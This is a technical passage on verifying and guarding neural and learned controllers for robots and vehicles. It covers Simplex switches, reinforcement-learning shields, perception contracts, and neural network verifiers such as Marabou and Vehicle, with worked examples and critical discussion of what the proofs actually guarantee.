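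The guarantee follows by induction. The robot starts in a recoverable state. At each step, either the switch has confirmed that the next state is recoverable, or the robot brakes, which by definition keeps it within the recoverable set. The argument doesn't depend on what the unverified controller does, so it holds for any network and any generated program, provided that neither can bypass the switch.

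A few lines of code can combine this switch with the type check and the clamp. Here `scanner()` returns the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, measured by a laser:

```python
1  def guarded_drive(v):                # requested speed in m/s
2      if not isinstance(v, (int, float)) or not math.isfinite(v):
3          return brake()
4      v = max(0.0, min(1.0, v))        # clamp
5      top = max(v, wheel_speed())      # highest speed in the next 0.1 s
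6      if scanner() - 0.1 * top < top**2 / 4:
7          return brake()
8      drive(v, seconds=0.1)
```

Line 6 predicts the distance one step ahead and compares it with the braking distance, which is *v*²/4 at this deceleration. Line 5 is necessary because a robot moving at 1 m/s doesn't slow to 0.2 m/s as soon as the program requests it.

For most machines the recoverable set has no such simple formula, so engineers have to approximate it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that an approximation that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the switch intervene too early and use the better controller less than it could. They calculated regions in advance for several verified path-following controllers and let the switch choose among the controllers as conditions changed. On a wheeled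 robot, this setup successfully guarded a neural controller trained to imitate another controller. "Safe" in this study means staying close enough to the planned path and heading, so the result doesn't cover people who step onto the path.

Another option is to simulate the fallback during operation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighter jets predicts where a fixed escape manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up, would take the aircraft. It starts the manoeuvre when that path would come too close to the terrain on its map. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot is the unverified controller in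 this case, and the calculation is the same whether or not the pilot is conscious. The designers also had to avoid intervening too early, and after tests with pilots they accepted interventions less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the manoeuvre could still avoid the ground.

A guard that simulates the fallback does not need it verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check each proposed escape plan as the system runs. When a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed, as long as that plan ends somewhere safe. They used this method to prove that groups of simulated F-16s under neural control would not collide, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

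Engineers also have to decide when the unverified controller regains control. If the switch returns control as soon as the state allows, the robot may alternate rapidly between driving and braking, which wears out its motors. A latched switch instead waits for a separate condition, such as a full stop or a person's approval. Hobbs and colleagues advise against pairing an unverified controller with a guard where a simple controller could do the job alone, since the guard adds parts that can fail.

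### Shields computed from a known model

Simplex needs someone to supply a fallback. A shield can be more flexible, because software computes every safe action from a set of rules and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game. At each turn, the environment makes any move the model allows, and then the controller chooses an action. The software finds every state from which the controller can obey the rules forever, however the environment moves. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

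Their example is a 100-litre water tank. With the valve open, between one and two litres flow in per second, and between zero and one litre flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds could add six litres and bring the level to 99. If the level is too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches four litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain three litres. The software derived both thresholds, which are not in the rules, from a game with 602 states.

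*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, KR 2026) applies the method to a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in plain language. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates each command into 17 bits that encode which feet touch the ground, the gait, a speed from 0 to 15, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and any disturbance. Typical rules forbid speeds above 3 on slippery ground, galloping on steep slopes, and jumping when the battery is low. The shield consists of a table of states and transitions, computed before the robot starts, and functions that supply a corrected action. It can remember earlier events, so a rule can also cover a sequence of steps.

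Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four robot designs in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 control steps, or 20 simulated seconds, per scenario:

| Source of the commands | Violations without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that also receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, a robot under human command broke a rule about once per scenario. The shield took an average of 0.095 milliseconds per step, out of the 20 available. The zero violations with the shield mainly confirm that the software enforces its own rules, which the method guarantees by construction. Those rules apply to the commanded speed, and the encoding contains no measurement of the robot's actual speed. If a robot is running at speed 12 when the ground becomes slippery, the shield can immediately command a speed of 3, but it has no measurement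 of how quickly the robot slows down.

### What the guarantee depends on

These guarantees hold whatever the network returns, but they depend on the guard's own measurement of the state. If the laser scanner in `guarded_drive` swept a horizontal plane 20 centimetres above the floor, it would detect the legs of a table but not the top, and a tall robot could drive into the edge. Engineers can allow for a known measurement error by shrinking the recoverable set, but an undetected sensor failure can make the fallback itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that causes the F-16 to roll upside down and pull into the ground, so the collision system must not act when a sensor it needs has failed. In *SafeTap*, the shield is given the terrain type. A real robot would probably need a neural network to recognise a slippery floor, and the guarantee would then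 depend on that network's output.

The model of the robot and its surroundings must also include everything that can really happen. If water enters the tank at three litres per second instead of two, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102 before the rules allow the valve to close. The tank then overflows even though the shield has behaved correctly according to its definition, which covers only environments that match the model. Similarly, if a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration, the robot still starts braking 0.28 metres from the door and hits it at about 0.66 m/s. Using the worst plausible deceleration in the formula prevents this, but makes the robot stop earlier on dry floors. People are harder to model because somebody can always step in front of a moving robot. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often settle for a weaker guarantee, passive safety,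 which excludes unavoidable harm that others cause.

Most guards fall back on stopping, which is not always safe. A delivery robot that halts in a forklift lane may be run over. If an arm is holding a hot pan over somebody's hand, a zero command like the one in Kumar's system would leave the pan there, and cutting power to the gripper may drop it. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting the power makes a fixed arm safe but makes a walking humanoid fall. Braking the joints doesn't help either, according to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project at the German university RPTU, because the robot becomes a standing pendulum and topples. An ISO safety standard for industrial robots that balance actively was still a committee draft in June 2026.

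Moving can be the wrong fallback too. Cruise's driverless cars in the US had software meant to minimise risks after a collision, but in some cases it made the car pull over "instead of remaining stationary", according to the company, quoted in a recall notice from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman pinned underneath it about 20 feet at 7 miles per hour. California's motor vehicle department said this probably made her injuries worse, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalls all its driverless cars after pedestrian hit and dragged* (2023). Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles.

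Simplex can handle such cases if engineers write the hazard into the rules. If standing in the forklift lane counts as a violation, the robot may enter only when it can get across, and its fallback inside the lane is to keep going. For the hot pan, the fallback might be to put it back on the hob. But the guard must then locate the hob and check whether it is clear, which may require a neural component.

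Finally, the guard has to act in time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the switch and the simple controller run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash can void it. A delay can void it too. Suppose the switch lets the robot drive on when it is 0.38 metres from the door, and a busy processor delays the next check so that it runs after 0.4 seconds instead of 0.1. The robot reaches the door at full speed before the check runs. Line 8 of `guarded_drive` can prevent this because its command expires after 0.1 seconds, but only if the motor controller is separate from the busy processor and brakes when a command expires. The calculation must also use the guard's longest running time. In the tests by Jäger and colleagues, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Even the longest took under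 10% of the control period, but the tests don't prove that no decision can take longer.

### Safety without success

A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies most of these guarantees. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish safety (freedom from harm) from reliability (consistent performance). Guards can also make a robot less useful. When Rodríguez and Sánchez gave their robot vague or playful commands, the shield changed about 7% of the actions and the average speed fell by 35%, from 10.95 to 7.08. They don't report how often the robot still did what the person wanted.

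The trials in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* show the difference because the same clamps applied to every version of the controller. In the cube-stacking task, the first seven versions never succeeded, while version 20 succeeded in 91% of trials. The improvement came from correcting how the code converted image positions into coordinates, retrying failed grasps and fixing the target position before placing the cube.

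In another task, the arm had to put a cola can in a bin. The first controller searched for a silver can, but the can looked red to the camera, so the arm waited for all 1,000 steps. The next controller averaged the positions of all the red pixels, including those of a red marker on the bin, so the arm moved towards the bin instead of the can. Clamps could not correct either mistake, because the arm can stand still or move to the wrong place without exceeding the limits. They also didn't prevent the remaining stacking failures, in which the gripper's fingers pushed the lower cube out of place. To reject the wrong object, a guard needs information from perception about what the gripper is about to close on.

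## How accurate must perception be for the program to stay safe?

A guard that has to recognise the right object or the nearest person depends on a neural network, so engineers need to know how accurate that network must be. For ordinary software they would look in the specification, but an image network has no natural one. Nobody can define in pixels which images show a person two metres away, because the person may be sitting, half hidden or dressed in the colour of the wall. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason such systems are hard to verify formally. Developers instead train the network on labelled examples and report its average accuracy, which doesn't show whether the errors occur where they are dangerous.

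Engineers can work out how accurate the network must be from what the program around it requires. For example, the threshold calculated earlier was 1.05 metres for a robot driving at 1 m/s towards a person standing still. The robot must stop once the person is closer than 0.55 metres, so `nearest_person` must return less than 1.05 whenever the true distance is below 0.55. At any greater distance it may return any number, because the robot will still have room to stop at the next check. A network can therefore meet this requirement even if it is wrong by 20 metres at long range, while one with an average error of two centimetres fails if it misses a single person at half a metre.

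### The weakest assumption

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute such requirements automatically and without examining the network. Like the quotient in Pacti, their method derives what a missing part must do from the parts already known. They split the system in two. *M*₁ contains the controller and the dynamics (how the vehicle responds to commands), both of which engineers can model. *M*₂ contains the camera and the network. For a safety property *P* and an assumption *A* about the estimates, they use this rule:

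If *M*₁ satisfies *P* whenever *A* holds, and *M*₂ satisfies *A*, then *M*₁ and *M*₂ together satisfy *P*.

The weakest assumption is the one that forbids nothing unnecessarily. *M*₂ satisfies it exactly when the whole system satisfies *P*, so every network that keeps the vehicle safe passes and every other network fails. To find it, the method needs a model with a finite number of states:

1. Check that *M*₁ satisfies *P* when every estimate is correct. Any violation here is a fault in the controller.
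2. Let the network return any estimate in any state, and mark every violation of *P* as an error.
3. Work backwards from the errors. If the vehicle's next movement leads to an error and no estimate can prevent it, mark the state before that movement as an error too.
4. Forbid every estimate that leads to an error. The sequences of estimates that remain form the weakest assumption.

Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses images from an aircraft's camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line and its angle to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the simplest version of the model, the position is left, centre or right, and the heading is left, straight or right, which gives nine possible estimates. The controller turns left for three of them, goes straight for three and turns right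 for three.

Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would take it past the angle limit, so it has to turn left. Three estimates produce a left turn: "right, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right". The last two are wrong but harmless. The other states leave more freedom:

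| True state of the aircraft | Safe commands | Permitted estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | All | 9 |
| Centre, pointing right | Left or straight | 6 |
| Right, pointing straight | Left or straight | 6 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 |

The states on the left mirror these. In the middle of the taxiway, the network can be completely wrong for one step without causing a violation.

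Păsăreanu and colleagues also ran the network on 11,108 images to measure how often it confuses these classes. In their published model, it correctly classifies a position on the right 60.2% of the time and a heading to the right 51.6% of the time. If the two errors are independent, as their model assumes, the network identifies the state "right, pointing right" correctly in only 31% of cases but returns a permitted estimate in 74%. The requirement is therefore much easier to meet than full accuracy, but about one estimate in four would still produce an unsafe command in this state.

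A program can't use this table while the aircraft is moving, because it has no access to the true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a second assumption that refers only to the estimates, and use it as a runtime monitor. The monitor starts from the aircraft's known initial position and in effect calculates its current position from the commands that the estimates have produced so far. If the next estimate would lead to an unsafe command, the monitor aborts the run. The monitor has only seven states, compared with 99 for the controller and dynamics. With a finer grid of 303 possible estimates, it had 301 states and took 82 seconds to generate.

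This monitor protects the aircraft whatever the network returns, but only if the aircraft moves exactly as in the model, where each command has a single result. A real aircraft drifts in a crosswind, so the calculated position would soon be wrong. The monitor also aborts often. For both tested versions of the network, the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

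Because the method ignores the network, it can also produce a requirement that no available network meets. An alternative is to measure a network's actual errors and then check whether the rest of the system can tolerate them.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract does this. Nautilus compares it to a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading 5 below the limit will never speed. For a camera, the permitted error depends on where the vehicle is, so the contract is a map *M* that assigns a set of estimates *M*(*x*) to each true state *x*. Let *h*(*x*, *e*) be the estimate that the perception module returns in state *x* and environment *e*, such as a particular light. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two conditions:

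- Conformance: *h*(*x*, *e*) lies in *M*(*x*) for every state *x* in the region of interest and every environment *e* in a chosen set *E*.
- Correctness: if the module could return any estimate in *M*(*x*), the closed loop of perception, controller and vehicle would still never leave a set *R* of permitted states.

Larger sets of allowed estimates make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. If both conditions hold, safety follows by induction, without any analysis of the network's weights. The vehicle starts in a state that the correctness proof covers, and each real estimate falls within the allowed set, so the next state is covered too.

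The idea grew out of work by Hsieh, Li and colleagues in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022). They centred each set where the network's estimates typically fall and made it as large as the safety requirement allowed. They then counted how many real estimates fell inside. In a study of lane keeping, the fit was sometimes poor in the safest states, where the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing along it.

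Astorga and colleagues met the same problem and traced it to the requirement. Their invariant demanded that the car move closer to the ideal position at every step. Suppose the car is one centimetre to the right of the centre line and the network places it one centimetre to the left. The car then steers right, away from the line, and breaks the invariant without being in any danger. They relaxed the condition to

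*V*(next state) ≤ max(*V*(present state), ρ),

where *V* combines the distance from the centre line and the error in heading. Below the small threshold ρ, *V* may rise again as long as it doesn't exceed ρ. They had divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions. Under the strict condition, every sampled image was safe in 22 regions, and under the relaxed one in 30. The network was the same in both cases, so part of the accuracy that a system seems to need can come from an unnecessarily strict requirement.

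Their contracts are decision trees. A learning algorithm proposes a tree that accepts all the safe pairs of true state and estimate in the training images. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the algorithm adds the pair as a counterexample and learns a new tree. One finished contract covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres to the left of the line and pointing back towards it. It consists of four inequalities on sums of true and estimated values, which a person can read but would be unlikely to guess.

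On 800 new simulated drives, the contracts learned under the relaxed condition at constant speed classified about 99.9% of estimates correctly in regions where all the training images had been safe. In regions where the network's errors on some training images had been dangerous, they classified 80% to 89% correctly, depending on the form of the contract.

### Finding the conditions to exclude

Li and colleagues use a simpler shape for *M*(*x*), a ball with a centre and a radius, and learn both from images:

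1. Draw *n* random combinations of state and environment, and record the module's estimate for each.
2. Fit the centre by regression, so that it follows any systematic bias in the estimates.
3. Fit the radius by quantile regression, so that a chosen share of the estimates lies inside the ball.

They choose the number of samples, *n*, with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured share is likely to exceed the true one. Keeping that gap to at most ε with confidence 1 − δ requires *n* = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). A gap of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000.

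The resulting balls may be too large for the controller to tolerate, so a refinement algorithm calculates every state the vehicle could reach at each moment if the estimates can fall anywhere in the balls. If all these states are permitted, the algorithm accepts the contract. If at some moment none of them is permitted, it reports a counterexample. If only some are permitted, it splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, learns a new contract and repeats the check.

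Li and colleagues' main test was a simulated aircraft landing by camera. The aircraft approaches at 10 m/s down a three-degree slope, from a height of 120 metres and a distance of 2.3 kilometres. A network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric algorithm uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The researchers varied the ambient light level from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun from about −6 to 34 degrees.

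After 12 rounds, the algorithm had removed many of the conditions with light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed a set of conditions with nearly normal light and the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees, where glare made the image too bright for the network to find the runway's points. At the same sun angles but with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, the sun made up for the dimness and the estimates were reliable. A minimum brightness rule would have allowed the conditions with glare and excluded these reliable ones.

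Simulated landings supported these boundaries. All 30 landings under the accepted conditions stayed in the corridor, while 8 of 10 under the excluded conditions left it. In a second study, a drone flew through a series of gates in fog and varying light. It stayed on course in all 20 flights under the accepted conditions and went off course in 19 of 20 under the excluded ones.

The accepted conditions can serve as a precondition for the landing skill. A program can measure the ambient light with a simple sensor and calculate the sun's angle from the time and place, so a guard could block the start of a landing in glare without using the network.

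### Contracts for stability

An aircraft can stay in its corridor while swinging from side to side. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, therefore set a stronger requirement, stability, under which the aircraft must approach its planned path. They use a Lyapunov function *V*, a number that measures how far the system is from its target, much like height in a bowl. If *V* keeps falling everywhere outside a target region, the system ends up inside it. The correctness condition then becomes

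∇*V*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *y*) ≤ −*W*(*x*) for every estimate *y* in *M*(*x*),

where *f* gives the aircraft's motion when the controller acts on *y*, and *W* is positive outside the target. The left-hand side is the rate at which *V* changes, so *V* must fall even with the worst estimate that the contract permits.

The target region contains the states within roughly 3.6 metres of the planned path. It can't shrink to the path, because an aircraft ten centimetres away may steer the wrong way if the estimate is off by a metre. To check the condition, the algorithm divides the states outside the target into small cells and calculates an upper limit on the rate of change in each. If any limit is zero or positive, it removes environments and learns a new contract, as in the earlier method. The algorithm found valid contracts for rendered images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports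 with varying brightness and snow.

### From an estimate to the possible true states

A perception contract maps true states to estimates, but a running program has only the estimate and must use it to infer the possible true states. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) introduce an inverse perception contract, which takes an estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. They trained a small neural network to return this set as an ellipsoid. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value and also large ones, because an ellipsoid that fills the room would always contain the true value but be too imprecise to help a robot land.

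They tested it on a real drone that had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high above a landing pad. After each measurement, the drone landed if the ellipsoid would fit in a box of that size. Otherwise it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed correctly in all ten trials, compared with one in ten for a version that relied on its first estimate. The perception module in this test was a conventional program that detects a printed marker, and most of its error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the drone.

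The inverse contract was sensitive to that delay. Sun and colleagues report that it missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements, although a single miss among the roughly 300 measurements they describe would already be 0.33%. When they increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, which made the images older, the miss rate rose to 11.05% with the same camera and pad.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses the same reversal to correct a car's perception as it drives. At each step, the correction works as follows:

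1. Take the network's estimate *y*.
2. Find all the true states that could have produced it, *M*⁻¹(*y*) = {*x* : *y* ∈ *M*(*x*)}.
3. Discard any state outside the invariant set *R*, since no safe command may exist there.
4. Select the riskiest of the remaining states.
5. Give the controller the values it would receive if the car were in that state.

For the robot in the corridor, an estimate of 1.4 metres might mean a true distance between 0.9 and 1.6 metres. The program would then act on 0.9 metres. This has the same effect as adding a margin to the stopping threshold, except that the margin can vary with the estimate.

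The accompanying proof needs a measure of risk for which any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. This is reasonable for following distance, because braking that is hard enough at 10 metres is also hard enough at 15. It is doubtful for steering. A car near the left edge of its lane must steer right, but the same command could take a car near the right edge out of the lane. If the possible states include both sides, a measure based on distance from the centre of the lane doesn't have the required property.

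The team tested the correction in a driving simulator. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a car in front, in 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 runs were safe when the controller received the true values. When two neural networks estimated those values instead, the car finished safely only in the nine runs in clear weather. The other 45, in fog and rain, ended in a collision or a departure from the lane. With the correction, the car finished safely in 33 of those 45 runs (73%) and in all nine clear ones. The 33 corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the car hadn't become safe merely by stopping.

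In the logs of the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was at some point outside the set *M*⁻¹(*y*). When that happened, the controller acted on a state it treated as the riskiest, but which could be safer than the real one. The team learned these sets from 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, using a network with random weights that gives a spread of answers to the same query. On test data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

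A missed state can't be the whole explanation, because the results differed sharply between the steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios corrected |
|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 of 15 |

Because 8.8% of the test data fell outside the sets, misses probably occurred in many of the successful runs too. Whether a miss led to a crash seems to have depended on how the controller reacted and where the car was at the time.

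### What is proved and what is measured

The correctness proof for the landing aircraft shows that, from every accepted starting state, the aircraft stays in the corridor if every estimate during the landing lies in *M*(*x*), as the contract requires, and the aircraft moves as the model predicts. The claim that real estimates lie in *M*(*x*) is empirical, and Li and colleagues support it with sampled images.

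The proof requires every estimate to conform to the contract, but the researchers set a target of 90% and measured 92.4%. In the 30 landings under accepted conditions, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates conformed, which leaves roughly 410 outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. Unless these misses were concentrated in a few landings, the proof's premise was false in most of the landings. One landing left the set of states calculated as reachable in the proof, although it stayed in the corridor. The evidence that these landings were safe therefore comes from observation, not from the proof, and 30 successes in 30 trials support a true success rate of at least about 90% with 95% confidence.

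The aircraft probably coped because the proof allows for the worst permitted estimate at every step, while real errors are usually smaller and don't all push in the same direction. But a conformance rate doesn't guarantee this. It counts every estimate outside the ball equally, whether the error is just over the limit or one kilometre. It is also an average over the sampled states, so the misses could all occur in the last few seconds before touchdown.

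With about 1,000 estimates per landing, an average of one miss in 20,000 gives at least a 95% chance that a whole landing conforms. To show this miss rate with 99.9% confidence, testers would need about 138,000 new images, drawn from the same conditions as real landings, without a single miss. Larger balls would make the rate easier to achieve, but the correctness proof might then fail. In the drone study, Li and colleagues lowered the target to 70% because the perception module was so sensitive.

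Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the balls to the same samples that it then counts. This may matter little with 40,000 samples, and counting on new images would remove the doubt. Sun and colleagues give a bound that accounts for fitting by adding a term of (12*L*/α)√(*p*/*N*) to the training loss, where *p* is the number of weights in the network, *N* is the number of samples, *L* measures how strongly the weights affect the result, and α is a constant from the training. Their network has about 11,000 weights and they had 5,000 samples, so the term exceeds 1 unless *L*/α is below about 0.06. An upper bound above 1 on a probability is uninformative, so the flight tests are the main evidence.

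Samples also represent only the conditions the researchers chose to vary. A contract learned from different light levels and sun angles provides no evidence about a scratched lens or a runway with new markings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only while conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

Even the correctness condition isn't always fully proved. Astorga and colleagues used a solver that works with approximate arithmetic and sometimes returned counterexamples that the contract already excluded. They accepted the contract if the solver found no genuine counterexamples, which they state is technically not a proof.

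Engineers can keep checking conformance after training, but they need the true state for comparison. Astorga and colleagues suggest checking in places with extra sensors, such as a test track that measures each car's position. A contract can reveal errors there before they cause harm. In one of their images, the network misidentified a three-lane road as a two-lane road, and the car kept its heading when it should have steered right. The car stayed within its invariant at low speed, so checking its position would not have revealed the error. The contract rejected the estimate because the same mistake would break the invariant at a higher speed.

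Proving conformance for all images would remove the need for sampling, but in 2022 Hsieh and colleagues considered such a proof "well beyond available verification techniques". The perception networks in their study were much larger than verification tools could handle, and a proof would also need a mathematical description of how a scene, its lighting and the camera produce an image.

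## Can a network be proved to meet its contract?

Hsieh and colleagues were writing about networks that process camera images. If a network's inputs are instead a few measurements, such as a distance and a speed, engineers can often use a neural network verifier to prove that it meets its contract for every permitted input. The verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs (the contract's assumption) and a condition on the outputs (the guarantee). It proves that the condition holds throughout the region, returns a counterexample from the region, or runs out of time.

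### A small network by hand

Suppose a network sets a robot's speed *v* from the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures in metres. It has two neurons of a common type, ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged:

*h*₁ = max(0, *d* − 0.5)
*h*₂ = max(0, *d* − 1.5)
*v* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The contract requires a speed of at most 0.5 m/s whenever the obstacle is within one metre. Tests can cover only some of these distances, but interval arithmetic covers them all by calculating with ranges. If *d* is between 0 and 1, then *d* − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so *h*₁ is between 0 and 0.5. *d* − 1.5 is negative throughout this range, so *h*₂ is 0. The speed is therefore between 0 and 0.5 m/s, which proves that the network meets the contract. If the limit were 0.3 m/s, a distance of one metre would be a counterexample.

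Now suppose the speed must also not exceed 1 m/s at any distance up to three metres. The ranges are 0 to 2.5 for *h*₁ and 0 to 1.5 for *h*₂, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.5 m/s on the speed. The network meets this requirement, but the calculation can't prove it because it combines the largest *h*₁, which occurs at three metres, with the smallest *h*₂, which occurs only at distances up to 1.5 metres.

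Splitting the region at 1.5 metres solves this. Below that distance *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 1, so the speed is at most 1. Above it both neurons are positive, and keeping their formulas instead of only their ranges gives *v* = (*d* − 0.5) − (*d* − 1.5) = 1.

The best current verifiers combine these two techniques by bounding each neuron with linear formulas and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. In the worst case, every additional neuron doubles the number of cases, so a verifier succeeds only if its bounds rule out most of them. A standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that use five numbers to advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Proofs for these networks originally took seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th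 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### From metres to network inputs

The small network took its input in metres, but most networks work better with inputs scaled to a range such as 0 to 1. The program's safety proof is about metres and speeds, while the verifier works with unitless scaled numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the verifier's proof to the safety proof. Engineers usually write the specification three times, for training, the verifier and the safety proof, and nothing guarantees that the versions agree.

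In the Vehicle language, engineers write the specification once, in physical units, together with the scaling. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes Vehicle as the only existing attempt to support this translation in a programming language.

The main example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a changing crosswind. At each step, a network receives the current sensor reading *r* and the previous one *q*, both in metres from the centre of the road, and returns a change *c* in the car's sideways velocity. The theorem to prove is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. The proof needs the network to satisfy one condition:

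|*c* + 2*r* − *q*| < 1.25 whenever |*r*| ≤ 3.25 and |*q*| ≤ 3.25

The term 2*r* − *q* is the position the car would reach at the next step if it kept moving as it just has. The controller must cancel this displacement to within 1.25 metres. For example, if the readings are 0.5 and then 1.0, 2*r* − *q* is 1.5, so *c* must be between −2.75 and −0.25.

The limit of 1.25 follows from the width of the road. The car may be up to 3 metres from the centre. A change in the wind can move it by 1 metre, and the sensor errors in 2*r* and *q* can together contribute up to 0.75 metres, which leaves 1.25. A car that was on the road at the last two steps will therefore be on it at the next one, and by induction at every later step.

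Vehicle compiles the specification into three forms:

- For training, it produces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network breaks the condition. If *c* + 2*r* − *q* is 1.75, for instance, the loss might be 0.5. Training adjusts the network to reduce it.
- For Marabou, a verifier, it converts everything to the network's scale. The scaling is (*x* + 4)/8, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the condition becomes 2.75 < *c* + 16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ < 5.25, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the scaled readings. Marabou searches for a violation of each inequality.
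- For Agda, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, it exports the condition as an established fact about the network. Agda then combines this fact with the induction argument to obtain the theorem.

Vehicle keeps the network outside Agda, because the largest networks verified entirely inside a proof assistant have a few hundred neurons. It instead stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If somebody retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version.

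Daggitt and colleagues call the example "a toy scenario" and note that real environments are "far more complicated". A real car would also have to reach destinations and avoid obstacles. The formula *c* = *q* − 2*r* meets the condition exactly, so this task doesn't need a network. Daggitt and colleagues also note that training on the loss doesn't guarantee that the network will pass verification, that the proof treats the network's arithmetic as exact although computers round, and that the Agda proof relies on both Vehicle and Marabou being correct.

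*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves the same road theorem in four proof assistants, then applies the method to a simulated drug-dosing device. The device's network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, and five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Marabou proved that the current concentration plus the peak from the next dose never exceeds the safe limit. A further proof of about 1,200 lines shows that the concentration then stays within the limit however many doses follow, provided each dose peaks before the next. By comparison, tools that analyse a network and its physical surroundings together rarely cover more than a few hundred time steps. The theorem rules out only overdoses,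 so a network that prescribed almost nothing would also satisfy it.

### Training inside a branching program

Vehicle trains the network against a condition that somebody has already derived from the program. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, train it against the safety of the whole program, including its branches. They give this example:

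```python
1  y = network(x)        # x is between -5 and 5
2  if y <= 1:
3      z = x + 10
4  else:
5      z = x - 5
6  assert z <= 1         # the safety requirement
```

Suppose the network's outputs range from −2 to 2. Line 3 then gives a *z* between 5 and 15, which is always unsafe, and line 5 gives a *z* between −10 and 0, which is always safe. Training makes small changes to the network to reduce a loss. If the loss is the worst violation, here 15 − 1 = 14, small changes to the network don't affect it, so it can't be used to choose which changes to make.

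Yang and Chaudhuri therefore weight each path by the share of the output range that leads to it. Outputs from −2 to 1 make up three quarters of the range, so the loss is 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. If training raises the lowest output from −2 to −1, the unsafe share falls to two thirds and the loss to about 9.3. Training can keep raising the lowest output until it is above 1 and the program always takes the safe branch.

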